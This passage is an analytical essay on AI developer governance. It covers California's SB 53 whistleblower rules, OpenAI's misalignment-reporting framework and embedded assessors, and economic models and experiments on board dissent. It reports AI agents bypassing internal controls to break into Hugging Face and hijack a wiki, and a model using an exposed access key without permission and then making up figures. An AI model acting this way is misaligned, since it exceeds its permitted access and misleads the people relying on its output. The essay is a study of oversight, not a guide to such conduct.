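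This is the only part of SB 53 that requires a company to report bad news to its board. The law refers to sharing the disclosures themselves, which should make it harder for a manager to summarize the reviewer's finding as "mitigations in progress". At OpenAI, the SSC's chair should also see the reports with the board's other regular papers. At Anthropic, the trustees of the Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to ask for them.

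The timing is much less helpful. If the reviewer files her report on the Friday before launch, just after the directors received the previous quarter's batch, the company can lawfully wait nearly three months before showing it to them. By then the model will have been on sale for longer than the two months she wanted for the fix. The rule matters most at companies that would prefer not to tell their directors, since a conscientious company would tell them at once.

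The channel also carries a legal risk for employees, as the Institute for Law & AI points out. Employees need only good faith to use it, but they are protected against retaliation only if they have "reasonable cause" to believe that the danger or violation exists. An employee with an honest hunch can therefore use the channel properly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

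### Protection without a reward

SB 53 puts an employee who sues over retaliation in a fairly strong position. Once she shows that her report probably contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. A judge can order temporary relief early in the case, and must consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. An appeal does not suspend that order. The law also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected reports, a useful rule in an industry where OpenAI once had departing staff sign agreements not to criticize it.

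The state can fine a company up to $10,000 for retaliating, according to the Institute for Law & AI. A large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to report an incident, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or breaking its own framework, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. A model that brings in $300 million a month would earn $1 million in under three hours. The bill originally set this $1 million maximum at $10 million.

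All of these rules reduce what an employee can lose by speaking. Under SB 53, she receives no payment for speaking and no share of any penalty the attorney general collects. If she wins her lawsuit, she gets back roughly what the company took from her, plus reasonable lawyers' fees if the court grants them. American securities law, by contrast, pays some whistleblowers part of what the government recovers.

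An employee who objects can also lose money without any retaliation. Suppose the reviewer owns $4 million of the company's shares and the delay lowers their price by 5 percent. She loses $200,000, and a ban on retaliation would not prevent that loss. Her colleagues lose money too, and they know her objection caused it. If she had kept quiet, she would have lost nothing unless the hospital attacks happened and somebody traced them to the model.

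### OpenAI's disclosure framework

SB 53 requires incident reports mainly for events that kill or injure people, and much of what went wrong at OpenAI in 2026 killed or injured no one. In July the company disclosed that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had bypassed internal controls during training and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had also known of agents hijacking a dormant German wiki that spring and had chosen not to disclose it, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident. The company acknowledged some other episodes only after outsiders reported them.

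On 16 September OpenAI published a voluntary policy, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Misalignment here means behaviour that departs from a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. Any employee can flag a case, and the safety and alignment teams then sort it into one of three tracks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, including those where it may have to notify an outside party, have no fixed timetable. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would presumably be complex, so the policy sets deadlines only for cases that are less damaging to disclose.

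Still, the policy improves on what came before. OpenAI released six reports with it, and Financial Express lists when the company discovered each case. In one, a model looking for earnings figures for a Californian county used an exposed access key without permission, failed to get the data and made the figures up. OpenAI discovered this on 25 May and published it 16 weeks later. The company now intends to publish reports before it has fully fixed a problem, which is commercially uncomfortable, and to list the important questions it cannot yet answer.

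Senior safety and alignment leaders at OpenAI decide whether a flagged case needs investigating, according to The Indian Express's *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. This is the weak point of the process, because they are managers and the company sets its own criteria, although it says it wants to develop more objective ones with regulators and other developers. OpenAI warned that its six reports were not a full account. In November, California's attorney general sued the company and said that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported. The lawsuit is some evidence that a state can be willing to fight a large local employer over safety.

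### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

Outsiders tested OpenAI's models long before this. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, OpenAI said that government institutes and independent laboratories had tested early versions and final candidates of its o3 model before release. But a test of a nearly finished model shows little about what happened during training or how the company uses unreleased models. After the Hugging Face break-in, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access".

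On 16 November OpenAI named four embedded assessors, and their terms differ a good deal:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside the company for four months. It will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success at tasks. It sets its own priorities within the access agreed.
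- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings.

*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes Apollo's terms, which include the clearest rules for a dispute. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its two public reports, even evidence that supports a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may then tell readers how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish something an employee told it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

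That safeguard works only if the assessors hear the fact. Apollo may talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it must bring OpenAI in before a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This leaves such an employee with almost no channel for bad news, because the company learns who she is before she has explained anything. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, also complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such arrangements, and that it expects to deepen them.

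OpenAI chose these terms soon after it dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information with outside collaborators. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in an open letter to the SSC, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. The assessors have little legal protection, because SB 53 does not protect evaluation companies from retaliation. OpenAI can decline to renew the contract of an assessor it finds troublesome. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed out that in many cases OpenAI can also approve or reject individual members of the research teams.

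The SSC can read the public reports, but its regular information comes from company leaders, who brief it on the safety evaluations for major releases, according to OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices*. The assessors could give the committee a second source that does not depend on those leaders. To help with the Monday release, they would have to be studying the right thing, and their findings would have to reach the committee before publication. METR is examining one training run, and Transluce is examining the alignment tests. Mowshowitz notes that none of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Transluce's second assessment, planned for early 2027, comes closest to this because it should include information on how test results affect release decisions.

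### "Who Can Say No?"

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, October 2026) proposes a disclosure that a company could publish without waiting for a law or for its rivals. To rule out answers that a communications department could write, each answer must name a person, give a date and a number, and describe a stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. If nobody has used or tested one, the company should say so.

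The first document is a governance map, which lists who can stop a large training run, the release of a very capable model or the use of agents outside a closed test environment. It also lists who can override that person and which body must be told about the override. An outsider could compare the map with a company's charter and, after a dispute, with what happened. Much of OpenAI's map is already public in its agreement with California. Anthropic's map would reveal more, because the company would have to name someone who can stop a release.

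A decision register would record, before anyone acts on an important decision, who supplied the evidence, who objected and why, who decided, and whether the decision could still be reversed. The company would later add the outcome. The public would see a summary without the evidence or the objectors' names. If hospital attacks followed the Monday release, an outsider could check whether somebody had warned the company and who had overruled the warning. Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. A count of halted releases is harder to interpret, since frequent halts might mean vigilant oversight or sloppy work beforehand.

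The two numbers are the time it took to build a model, from the start of training until it was ready for release, and the time an independent team with full access took to complete a review whose scope it had fixed in advance. If one model took eight months to build and three to check, and its successor took four to build and five to check, an outsider could see that checking was falling behind. No particular gap between the numbers marks where danger begins, so the company would also publish a rule on which checks must be complete before the next step. The Hugging Face case suggests why the lag matters. OpenAI's engineers saw some of the agents' unauthorized traffic in May, but nobody understood its significance until an audit in July.

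OpenAI's current assessors could not supply the second number, because none of them has full access. Until an outside supervisor exists, the company would run both clocks itself, and it could start the first one late or leave awkward decisions out of the register. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that companies will game the figures. They also disclose that three of the four authors work on tools for this kind of decision review, which gives those three a stake in the idea.

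They designed the first step to be easy for companies, so a company's willingness to publish a map would reveal little about how it behaves in a conflict where it has much to lose. The harder step comes later, when a contract gives an outsider the power to stop a training run or a release. They concede that if such a stop threatened years of work, a laboratory could withdraw from the contract or move the work to another jurisdiction, and they expect that lasting oversight will need a statute.

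Their treatment of objectors has a similar gap. They want the pay and promotion of anyone who challenges a decision not to depend on its going ahead, and they want the supervisor to keep the objector's name. They propose no reward for objecting. There is no supervisor in the first stage, so the company would hold the list of people who objected to its decisions.

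## What economic theory predicts about independent directors and silence

Board minutes record which directors vote no, so a company can punish them. Economists have built formal models to explain why boards so often stay quiet.

Most of these models are about directors who ought to protect shareholders from a poor chief executive. A hazardous product raises a similar problem, because somebody again has to bring unwelcome news to people who would rather not act on it. But removing a poor chief executive makes shareholders richer, while holding back a product usually costs them money at first.

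### What the chief executive tells the board

*A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) starts from the fact that directors both advise and monitor the chief executive. Its key assumption is that he has information the directors need and can choose whether to share it. In the model, he also prefers some projects for reasons of his own, such as keeping control.

A chief executive who tells the board what he knows gets better advice, but the directors can also see more easily when to overrule him, and an independent board will look harder for reasons to do so. With a lenient board, the advice is worth the risk and he talks. As the board becomes more independent, the risk grows until he prefers to say less. A very independent board may therefore be keen to monitor him but know too little to do it. For this reason, Adams and Ferreira conclude that a board friendly to management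 can be the best one.

A friendly board can be the best one for shareholders, who profit from its advice. The hospitals in the invented case of the Monday release would gain nothing from that advice. A friendly board might hear about the reviewer's finding on Friday because the chief executive is confident that the board won't stop the launch. A strict board would stop the launch if it knew, so the chief executive shows it the slide marked "mitigations in progress" instead.

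OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) looks like an extreme case of the strict board. It can halt a release but can offer little commercial advice, so executives gain almost nothing by volunteering awkward facts to it. But the model's prediction weakens if the chief executive isn't the board's only source of information. The quarterly reports that California's SB 53 requires and the OpenAI Foundation's right of access to employees both bypass him. Such rules help most when a board is independent enough to use what it learns.

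The chief executive in this model already has the facts, but with a new kind of product, someone must first decide which facts to collect. Gregor and Michaeli (2022), in *Board Bias, Information, and Investment Efficiency*, study a chief executive who gathers evidence about a project and then decides whether to put it to the board. When the project is novel, he also controls what kind of evidence he gathers, and they find a benefit in a board whose preferences differ from his. One explanation is that directors who would approve anything give him no reason to run a test that might embarrass him, whereas sceptical directors need to be persuaded by the evidence.

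An AI developer designs many of the tests for its own models, so both effects could occur at once. A strict board might hear less of what managers know but still make them find out more. Which effect matters more depends on whether the worst dangers are ones that managers hide or ones that nobody has looked into. The break-in at Hugging Face was partly of the second kind, since nobody at OpenAI understood its early signs.

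Independence may also decline as a company succeeds. *The Role of Boards of Directors in Corporate Governance* (Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach, 2008) describes an earlier model by Hermalin and Weisbach in which the chief executive bargains with the board over his salary and how closely it will watch him. A chief executive who has done well is hard to replace, which gives him bargaining power. Directors already have what they consider the right amount of independence, so they seem to lose almost nothing by giving up a little, while every extra dollar of salary costs the company a full dollar. They therefore concede some independence. An outside body that appoints directors removes much of this bargaining, although at Anthropic the trustees must consult the chief executive when they choose their own successors.

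### Directors who doubt and vote yes

Even a fully informed director may say nothing. *Board effectiveness and board dissent* (Warther, 1998), as Adams and colleagues summarize it, models a board in which each director privately receives evidence about how good the managers are. The board would do best to pool this evidence. But a director who reveals a doubt and turns out to be in the minority may lose her seat, so she has to guess what the others think before she speaks. As a result, all the directors can vote yes despite their doubts, each taking the others' votes as a sign of confidence.

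In *A Theory of Corporate Boards and Forced CEO Turnover*, Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu (2012) model directors who own shares and vote on whether to dismiss a chief executive. She can punish directors who vote against her and lose, for example by not renominating them. If the punishment does them no harm, directors vote according to their own evidence, and majority voting works well under reasonable conditions. If it harms them enough, the board may keep a chief executive whom most members privately consider incompetent. Letting directors talk before the vote doesn't change the result much if speaking frankly also harms them.

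A director's chance of winning a vote can fall quickly as she becomes less confident that her colleagues will join her. Suppose a board of seven needs four votes to delay a release, and one director who wants the delay thinks each of her six colleagues has a 50 percent chance of joining her, independently of the others. She then has a 66 percent chance of getting the three allies she needs. If she thinks each colleague has only a 20 percent chance of joining, her chance of winning falls to 10 percent. Her colleagues are making the same calculation about her. An empty seat also lowers her chance where the chief executive can break a tie, as at Anthropic in October 2026, because she still needs three allies but has only five colleagues to find them among. If each has a 50 percent chance of joining her, her chance of winning falls from 66 to 50 percent.

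In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, bad public news about the company encourages directors to act on their private doubts, since each knows that the others have seen it too. After good public news, some directors who would otherwise have voted no stay silent. At an AI developer, an AI model passing every published safety threshold is good public news, so an SSC member who privately doubted that model would have good reason to expect little support.

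Their directors also tend to wait. As bad results accumulate, their shares lose value and potential allies become easier to find, so the vote comes after much of the damage. For shareholders, the damage is a lower share price. In the Monday case, the directors might come together only after news of the attacks on the hospitals.

In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, insiders have better evidence than outsiders but face a greater penalty for dissent. The best board therefore has as many insiders as it can while keeping enough outsiders for everyone to vote honestly. An engineer on the board would probably understand the reviewer's finding sooner than the head of a drug company, but dissent would be riskier for her because her boss would be on the board too.

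### Reputation without any threat

Directors may hide disagreement even if nobody can remove them. Visser and Swank (2007), in *On Committees of Experts*, study a committee whose members want to make a good decision and also want outsiders to think they are well informed. Members can share what they know before they vote. The main assumption is that outsiders judge them by what they can see of the committee. Well-informed people tend to reach the same answer to the same question, so an open split suggests that at least some members were badly informed. The committee shows a united front to avoid that suspicion.

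Legal protection does little about this kind of silence, because the penalty for speaking up is what other people think of the director. It is also unclear which reputation a director should want. Hermalin and Weisbach (2003), in *Boards of Directors as an Endogenously Determined Institution*, point out that some directors gain from being known as good monitors, but that a reputation for not making trouble for chief executives can be valuable too.

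The same concern for reputation also makes the unexpected decision more attractive, because a committee that departs from the obvious course seems to know something others don't. If everyone expects a launch, this could favor a delay, but only if outsiders can see the decision. A committee that quietly holds a model back for two months gets no credit for it. OpenAI doesn't have to publish the number of releases the SSC has delayed, but doing so might make members a little more willing to delay others.

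Publishing the discussion itself is less promising. Swank, Swank and Visser (2007) argue in *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* that if a committee must release transcripts, its members will settle their differences in private beforehand. Directors could do the same with the decision register that Rosenbacke and colleagues propose, recording an objection only after everyone has agreed how to answer it. An engineer's written report is harder to sanitize because it exists before the directors meet.

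Visser and Swank find that committee members who care about their reputations distort what they tell each other if their preferences are far from those of the member with the deciding vote. If a guardian's appointee held that vote and was very cautious, she might therefore get worse information from her colleagues than a moderate director would, much as a strict board gets worse information from the chief executive. Visser and Swank conclude that the best voting rule accepts a deciding member whose preferences differ somewhat from the public's in return for franker discussion.

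It also matters whether anyone ever learns who was right. A later paper, *Committees As Active Audiences* (Swank and Visser, 2018), deals with committees that never find out, even after the decision. A successful delay leaves a board in the same position. If the company fixes the model and no hospital is attacked, nobody can show that an attack would have happened, but the $600 million of lost sales appears in the accounts. The director who insisted on the delay may look overcautious for years.

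### What pay rewards, and what nobody can measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) explains how pay can lead an honest worker to neglect part of her job. She divides her effort between two tasks, and her employer can measure only one. The key assumption is that effort on one task makes effort on the other more burdensome, as it does for anyone with a full week. If the employer pays more for the measured task, she spends more time on it and less on the other. In the paper's example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores may spend less time on curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task matters enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat salary and rely on people's willingness to do a reasonable amount of both.

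An executive who receives a bonus for this year's revenue is in the teacher's position. She can spend Friday preparing the launch or asking what the reviewer found, but only the launch affects her bonus. A safety bonus seems the natural remedy. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers one version, performance share units, which typically deliver a variable number of shares after three years. Employees would get more shares if the company met its safety goals and fewer if accidents happened.

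The chapter describes two weaknesses. The first is that whoever measures safety would have great influence over pay, so the chapter suggests an outside referee similar to Anthropic's Trust. The second is that some dangers will appear long after three years, but recruits won't accept pay that arrives much later than that. Holmström and Milgrom's reasoning raises another problem, which would remain even if the referee were honest. If the payout depends on the number of recorded incidents, employees can earn more by recording fewer. Reducing the revenue bonus of the people who decide on releases avoids this problem because it doesn't require measuring safety.

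Tirole (2001), in *Corporate Governance*, applies a similar concern about measurement to managers. Profits and the share price are poor measures of a manager's performance, but shareholders can use them to set pay and decide whom to dismiss. Once a manager must also serve employees, customers and the public, there is no comparable measure of her performance, and she can defend almost any decision by naming a group that benefits. Tirole's argument assumes that nobody can measure the other groups' welfare nearly as well as profit.

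That describes the directors of a public benefit corporation (PBC) fairly well. In the Monday case, they could justify launching by pointing to patients the model would help, or delaying by pointing to patients in the hospitals under attack. OpenAI's rule that directors may consider only the mission on safety questions prevents them from using profit as an excuse, but there is still no agreed measure of whether a release benefited humanity. It is easier to check procedure, such as whether the reviewer's finding reached the directors before they voted and whether the company followed its own safety framework.

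The case for pursuing profit alone, which some readers draw from Tirole's argument, is strongest where contracts and laws already protect everyone other than shareholders. But few laws yet cover the harms that AI developers warn about.

### The price of speaking up, in numbers

Many of these pressures fit into one inequality. A director who wants to object to a release will do so if

q(b + R) > c + qe

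Here q is the chance that the objection succeeds when the release would otherwise have gone ahead, and b is roughly what the director would pay out of her own pocket to prevent the harm. R is a reward she receives if she succeeds, c is the expected cost of being dropped from the board, and e is what she loses on her shares if the company delays the release.

In an illustrative case, a director's objection has a 20 percent chance of success, she values avoiding the harm at $500,000, and her seat is worth $1.5 million to her in future fees and standing. A 30 percent risk of removal therefore costs her $450,000 on average.

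| Risk of removal | Loss on her shares | Expected benefit, no reward | Expected cost | Reward needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | none | $100,000 | $450,000 | more than $1.75 million |
| 5% | none | $100,000 | $75,000 | none |
| 5% | $0.3 million | $100,000 | $135,000 | more than $175,000 |
| 30% | $0.3 million | $100,000 | $510,000 | more than $2.05 million |

In this example, a director who faces a 30 percent risk of losing her seat for speaking up stays silent unless someone offers her a very large reward. If the risk falls to 5 percent, she speaks up without any reward. If she then acquires some shares, she goes silent again, even though her seat is just as safe. An independent director can easily be in this position, because stock exchange rules limit her ties to the company but not her shareholding.

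Moving e to the other side gives q(b + R − e) > c. If a successful objection would reduce the value of her shares by more than she thinks preventing the harm is worth, then without a reward she stays silent even when her seat is completely secure. Once she has protection, a modest reward can be enough to make her object. She needs $175,000 if her risk of losing the seat is 5 percent, and $2.05 million if it is 30 percent. But paying directors for successful objections would also attract objections from people who mainly want the money.

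Allies can also substitute for a reward. With a 5 percent risk and shares at stake, she speaks up if her chance of success is above 37.5 percent, so promises of support from one or two colleagues might be enough. In Warther's model, only directors who object and lose are in danger, so allies would both raise her chance of success and lower her risk of removal. The table doesn't include the second effect, since it holds the risk of removal fixed.

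The least certain number is b, the value a director places on avoiding the harm. A director who valued avoiding it at $2.6 million would object even in the worst row of the table, with no reward and little protection. A mission guardian that can recognize and appoint such people may therefore achieve more than one that offers ordinary directors better terms. But it has to judge candidates' character before they have faced a conflict in which objecting would hurt them, and candidates know what it hopes to hear.

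In Chemmanur and Fedaseyeu's model, shares have the opposite effect. Directors lose money if a bad chief executive stays, so owning more shares makes them more willing to dissent. Both results are right for their own case. Even in a costly conflict, e shrinks if the hazard would eventually damage the company while the director still owns the shares.

### Employees and partners with a stake in the profits

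The pressure on this director comes from people who can remove her or from her own shares. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* argues that "superstakeholders", meaning employees and suppliers who hold large claims on future profits, can push an AI developer towards profit whatever its charter says, even though they have no board seat and hardly any votes.

A start-up needs scarce engineers and enormous computing power, and it can't afford to pay for all of it in cash, so it pays partly in shares. Employees on a plain salary prefer a steady company because they gain little from its success and could lose their jobs if it fails. Owning shares makes employees readier to accept risk, since they gain enormously if the company succeeds. Fear of unemployment might normally hold them back, but skilled AI developers find new jobs easily.

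Employees and business partners such as Microsoft also have more leverage than ordinary investors, because the company can't operate without them. Sam Altman once told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be effectively paralyzed if Microsoft cut off its servers. The chapter argues that OpenAI and Anthropic carefully shielded their boards from shareholders, then gave the profit motive to people who were harder to resist. Shielding OpenAI's nonprofit board may even have made it less aware of this danger. Because it had no ordinary shareholders to answer to and little contact with daily work, it could have misjudged how employees and Microsoft would react when it dismissed Altman, though the chapter says it "can only speculate" about this.

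If the diagnosis is right, companies should pay people in something other than shares. The chapter describes two kinds of debt that could raise the cash. A company would not have to repay the first kind if it met its social goals. The second would turn into shares if the founders abandoned the mission, reducing everyone else's stake. Both need lenders who care enough about the mission to accept a poor return, and the chapter suggests there are probably too few.

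The argument rests on different assumptions for suppliers and employees. Microsoft's motives are fairly clear, because its directors answer to its own shareholders and its share price fell when news of Altman's dismissal broke. For employees, the argument assumes that those who own shares would turn on the board to protect the value of their shares. This only has to be true of the people the company can't replace. If only thirty engineers can carry out the largest training runs, the departure of twenty might be enough, whatever thousands of others believe.

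The staff revolt of November 2023 can't settle the matter. Employees had a great deal of money at stake. A share sale a few months later valued OpenAI at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before, and after the dismissal outside investors considered writing their stakes down to zero. But employees could also have threatened to resign out of loyalty to Altman, because they sincerely believed a wrecked company could not serve its mission, or because they didn't want to be the one colleague who hadn't signed the letter. Because nearly everyone signed, we can't usefully compare employees with large stakes to those with small ones.

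Near its end, the chapter notes that employees who doubt the warnings about AI may prefer to work for less scrupulous companies that pay more. If so, the people who remain at a mission-driven company should care about the mission more than most. That would weaken the pull towards profit at the companies the chapter is about, which also counts against its main argument.

The size of the loss matters as much as the motive. If a two-month delay lowered the share price by 5 percent, an engineer with $4 million in shares would lose $200,000. If she resigned in protest, she could forfeit any shares she hadn't yet earned, which might well be worth more. Her threat to leave is therefore credible only if a rival would make up the difference. But when a board dismisses the chief executive and investors talk of writing the company down to zero, she could lose all $4 million. Threatening to leave then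 becomes a sensible way to get the decision reversed, even if she would much rather stay.

The superstakeholder argument is therefore strongest for drastic acts, such as removing a popular chief executive or ending a company's largest training run, and weaker for a short delay to one product. This favors OpenAI's arrangement over Anthropic's, since employees are more likely to protest over a fight about who sits on the board than over an order to delay one product.

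## Laboratory experiments on dissent and paid whistleblowing

Laboratory experiments can isolate what causes people to object to a profitable decision. A formal model or a single staff revolt can't establish how many people would object, or what would persuade more of them to do so. In the experiments on whistleblowing, volunteers also make choices that cost them money, which surveys don't require.

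### Appointed objectors and real ones

The easiest way for a group to get an objection is to appoint a devil's advocate, a member whose job is to argue against the favored plan whether or not she agrees with it. In 1990 the management scholar Charles Schwenk reviewed the research on this technique and found, according to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), that people exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgments than people who were not. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, by Valacich and Schwenk, reports that the usual comparison was with groups that relied on expert advice and had no conflict built into their discussion, so the research shows that a devil's advocate is better than no objector at all.

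The psychologist Charlan Nemeth asked whether a devil's advocate works as well as someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one experiment, in which participants considered a compensation case. The researchers programmed the votes in advance and gave the real dissenter and the devil's advocate identical arguments, so that only their sincerity differed. An early study found that a devil's advocate mostly prompted people to think of further support for the view they already held.

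Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. They compared a real dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion the group didn't know, one known to believe what she was arguing, and one known to believe the opposite. The real dissenter did better than all three. Even sincere belief apparently has less effect when the group knows the role was assigned. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth said that you can't truly argue with a person who is pretending.

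Working people show a similar pattern, which makes it less likely that students are simply bad at the role. *Productive conflict in group decision making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three. In some groups all three members had privately chosen the same option beforehand, and in others one member had chosen differently. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate. The study measured whether groups looked mainly for information that supported their favorite. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did, partly because it made groups less confident and less committed to their first choice. Similarly, an AI company's board that already agrees about a launch is likely to ask for the tests that will confirm its view.

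Dissent can improve a group's decision even when the dissenter is wrong. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, by Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 135 groups of three chose among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the evidence, and the members could tell which candidate was best only by combining what they knew. Groups that agreed on a wrong candidate before the discussion almost never found the best one. Groups that disagreed found the best one significantly more often, even when every member had started with a wrong choice, mainly because they discussed the evidence more intensively. If the reviewer in the invented case of the Monday release were mistaken about the hospitals, her objection could still lead the sales team or the engineers to share something they knew but had not thought to mention.

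### Two people who refuse

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were increasingly strong electric shocks. The stranger was an actor, and the shocks were fake. In a standard version, 26 of 40 volunteers (65 percent) continued to the maximum of 450 volts. In a variation, each volunteer worked beside two of Milgram's assistants posing as volunteers. One refused to continue at 150 volts and the other at 210. In this version, four of 40 volunteers (10 percent) continued to the maximum.

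The economist Randall Morck (2008), in *Behavioral finance in corporate governance*, used these results to explain why directors so seldom challenge a chief executive. He describes agents who obey too readily, whereas economists usually worry about agents who serve themselves at the expense of the people they work for. He notes that obedience weakened when peers dissented, when two authorities disagreed, and when the authority was far away. He suggests that independent directors, a chair who isn't the chief executive, and committees that exclude the chief executive might weaken it in a boardroom. He concedes that evidence from actual boards is scant, perhaps because genuinely independent directors are hard to identify.

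In the voting models of silence, allies help because they bring votes. Each volunteer in Milgram's variation could have stopped without anyone else's vote, so the two refusals changed only what seemed acceptable. A second doubter may therefore help a director even when she cannot win the vote.

The analogy with boards is imperfect. The volunteers had to decide within minutes, in front of a stranger, while hearing the supposed victim protest. Directors can take a week and consult a lawyer, which should make refusal easier, but the people they might harm are absent and unknown, which makes it harder. The two assistants refused because Milgram paid them to, whereas the first director to refuse would have to bear the consequences herself.

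### Insiders, watchdogs and a vote

Voting does matter when a board must approve a project. *Corporate board composition, protocols, and voting behavior* (Gillette, Noe and Rebello, 2003) simulated such a board. A few participants played insiders, who knew whether a project was good or bad for the company but gained from it either way. The majority played watchdogs, who gained only if the project was good. The watchdogs could not see its quality but knew that such projects did harm on average. Everyone voted after a discussion.

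In theory, the insiders could agree among themselves to recommend every project, and watchdogs who expected this would block everything, including the good projects, leaving all the players worse off. This seldom happened in the laboratory. Insiders generally recommended only good projects and watchdogs generally allowed them, even when the insiders could confer privately after the open discussion. The results did not differ significantly under other rules about who could talk to whom.

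The game also included a possible fine on all insiders if their votes split. In the model, the fine keeps insiders honest, because an insider who expects the others to tell the truth has no reason to lie alone. This is the opposite of the usual worry that punishing dissent protects bad decisions. In the experiment, however, the fine made little difference to the outcome.

In a follow-up with university students, Gillette, Noe and Rebello, in *Board structures around the world*, compared several kinds of board:

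- Boards made up only of insiders, in the earlier experiment, almost always chose what suited the insiders.
- Boards where insiders had a majority of one did better, but often accepted bad projects.
- Two-tier boards, in which the insiders voted first and a separate board of watchdogs then decided, often rejected good projects.
- Single boards where watchdogs had a majority of one chose the best policy for the company in 93 percent of sessions. Removing more insiders hardly changed this.

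OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) resembles the separate board of watchdogs, since it rules on releases that managers already want. On this evidence, it would tend to be too cautious. Anthropic's board, with a majority elected by its Trust, resembles the single mixed board, which did best. But the experiment judged caution by its effect on the company's value, and too much caution about a dangerous model would do less harm to the public than too little.

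A larger difficulty is that the watchdogs wanted the right outcome because the researchers paid them to. An independent director who owns shares and gains from the launch has the same motives as an insider. The experiment therefore supports giving a majority of board seats to people whose interests match the public's, and they are harder to find than people without ties to management.

### Rewards, fines and orders to report

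Unlike the insiders on these boards, who had to vote, an employee can keep quiet. Schmolke and Utikal (2016), in *Whistleblowing*, tested ways to change that. They divided 505 participants in Erlangen, Germany, into groups of five and gave each person 100 points, worth five cents apiece. One person could gain 20 points by making a change that also gave a second person 20, took 40 from a third and left the fourth's payoff the same. The fifth didn't know what had happened, but could take points from the wrongdoer if somebody reported him. Reporting cost six points.

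Each group played under one of six conditions. The table shows the percentage of participants who chose to report, first overall and then by how the misconduct affected them.

| Condition | All | Gained | Unaffected | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 33% | 12% | 18% | 71% |
| Order to report | 55% | 47% | 41% | 76% |
| Reward of 10 points | 77% | 44% | 88% | 100% |
| Reward of 50 points | 89% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
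| Fine of 10 points for silence | 91% | 87% | 93% | 93% |
| Fine of 50 points for silence | 94% | 94% | 89% | 100% |

The column for people who gained is the most relevant to an AI developer, because its employees own shares. Only 12 percent of the participants in that column reported without an incentive. The small reward more than covered the cost of reporting, but most of them still did not report. Each percentage comes from only 15 to 18 people, so the gaps between neighboring figures mean little, but the rise from 12 percent to 78 percent is too large to dismiss.

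Fines worked best, but Schmolke and Utikal doubt that this would carry over to real companies. In the game, anyone who kept quiet when it was their turn to report was fined automatically, but a real authority that needs informants usually doesn't know who is keeping quiet. An order to report is less effective but costs almost nothing, and a company could add one to its employment contracts now.

A second experiment, with 364 participants and no payments for reporting, varied who received the report. Of the victims, 76 percent reported the misconduct when it had also hurt the recipient, 44 percent when the recipient was unaffected, and 41 percent when the recipient had profited. As punishment, recipients who had profited took about 8 points from the wrongdoer on average, compared with 62 for unaffected recipients and 73 for those who had lost. Unaffected recipients punished far more than those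 who had profited but received hardly more reports, so a mission guardian might have to show employees that it acts on what they send.

*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment suggesting that internal reporting channels may do harm when punishment is mild and hesitant. The channel that SB 53 requires has the same weakness, because the law leaves it to the directors to act on the reports they see.

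### When other people are watching

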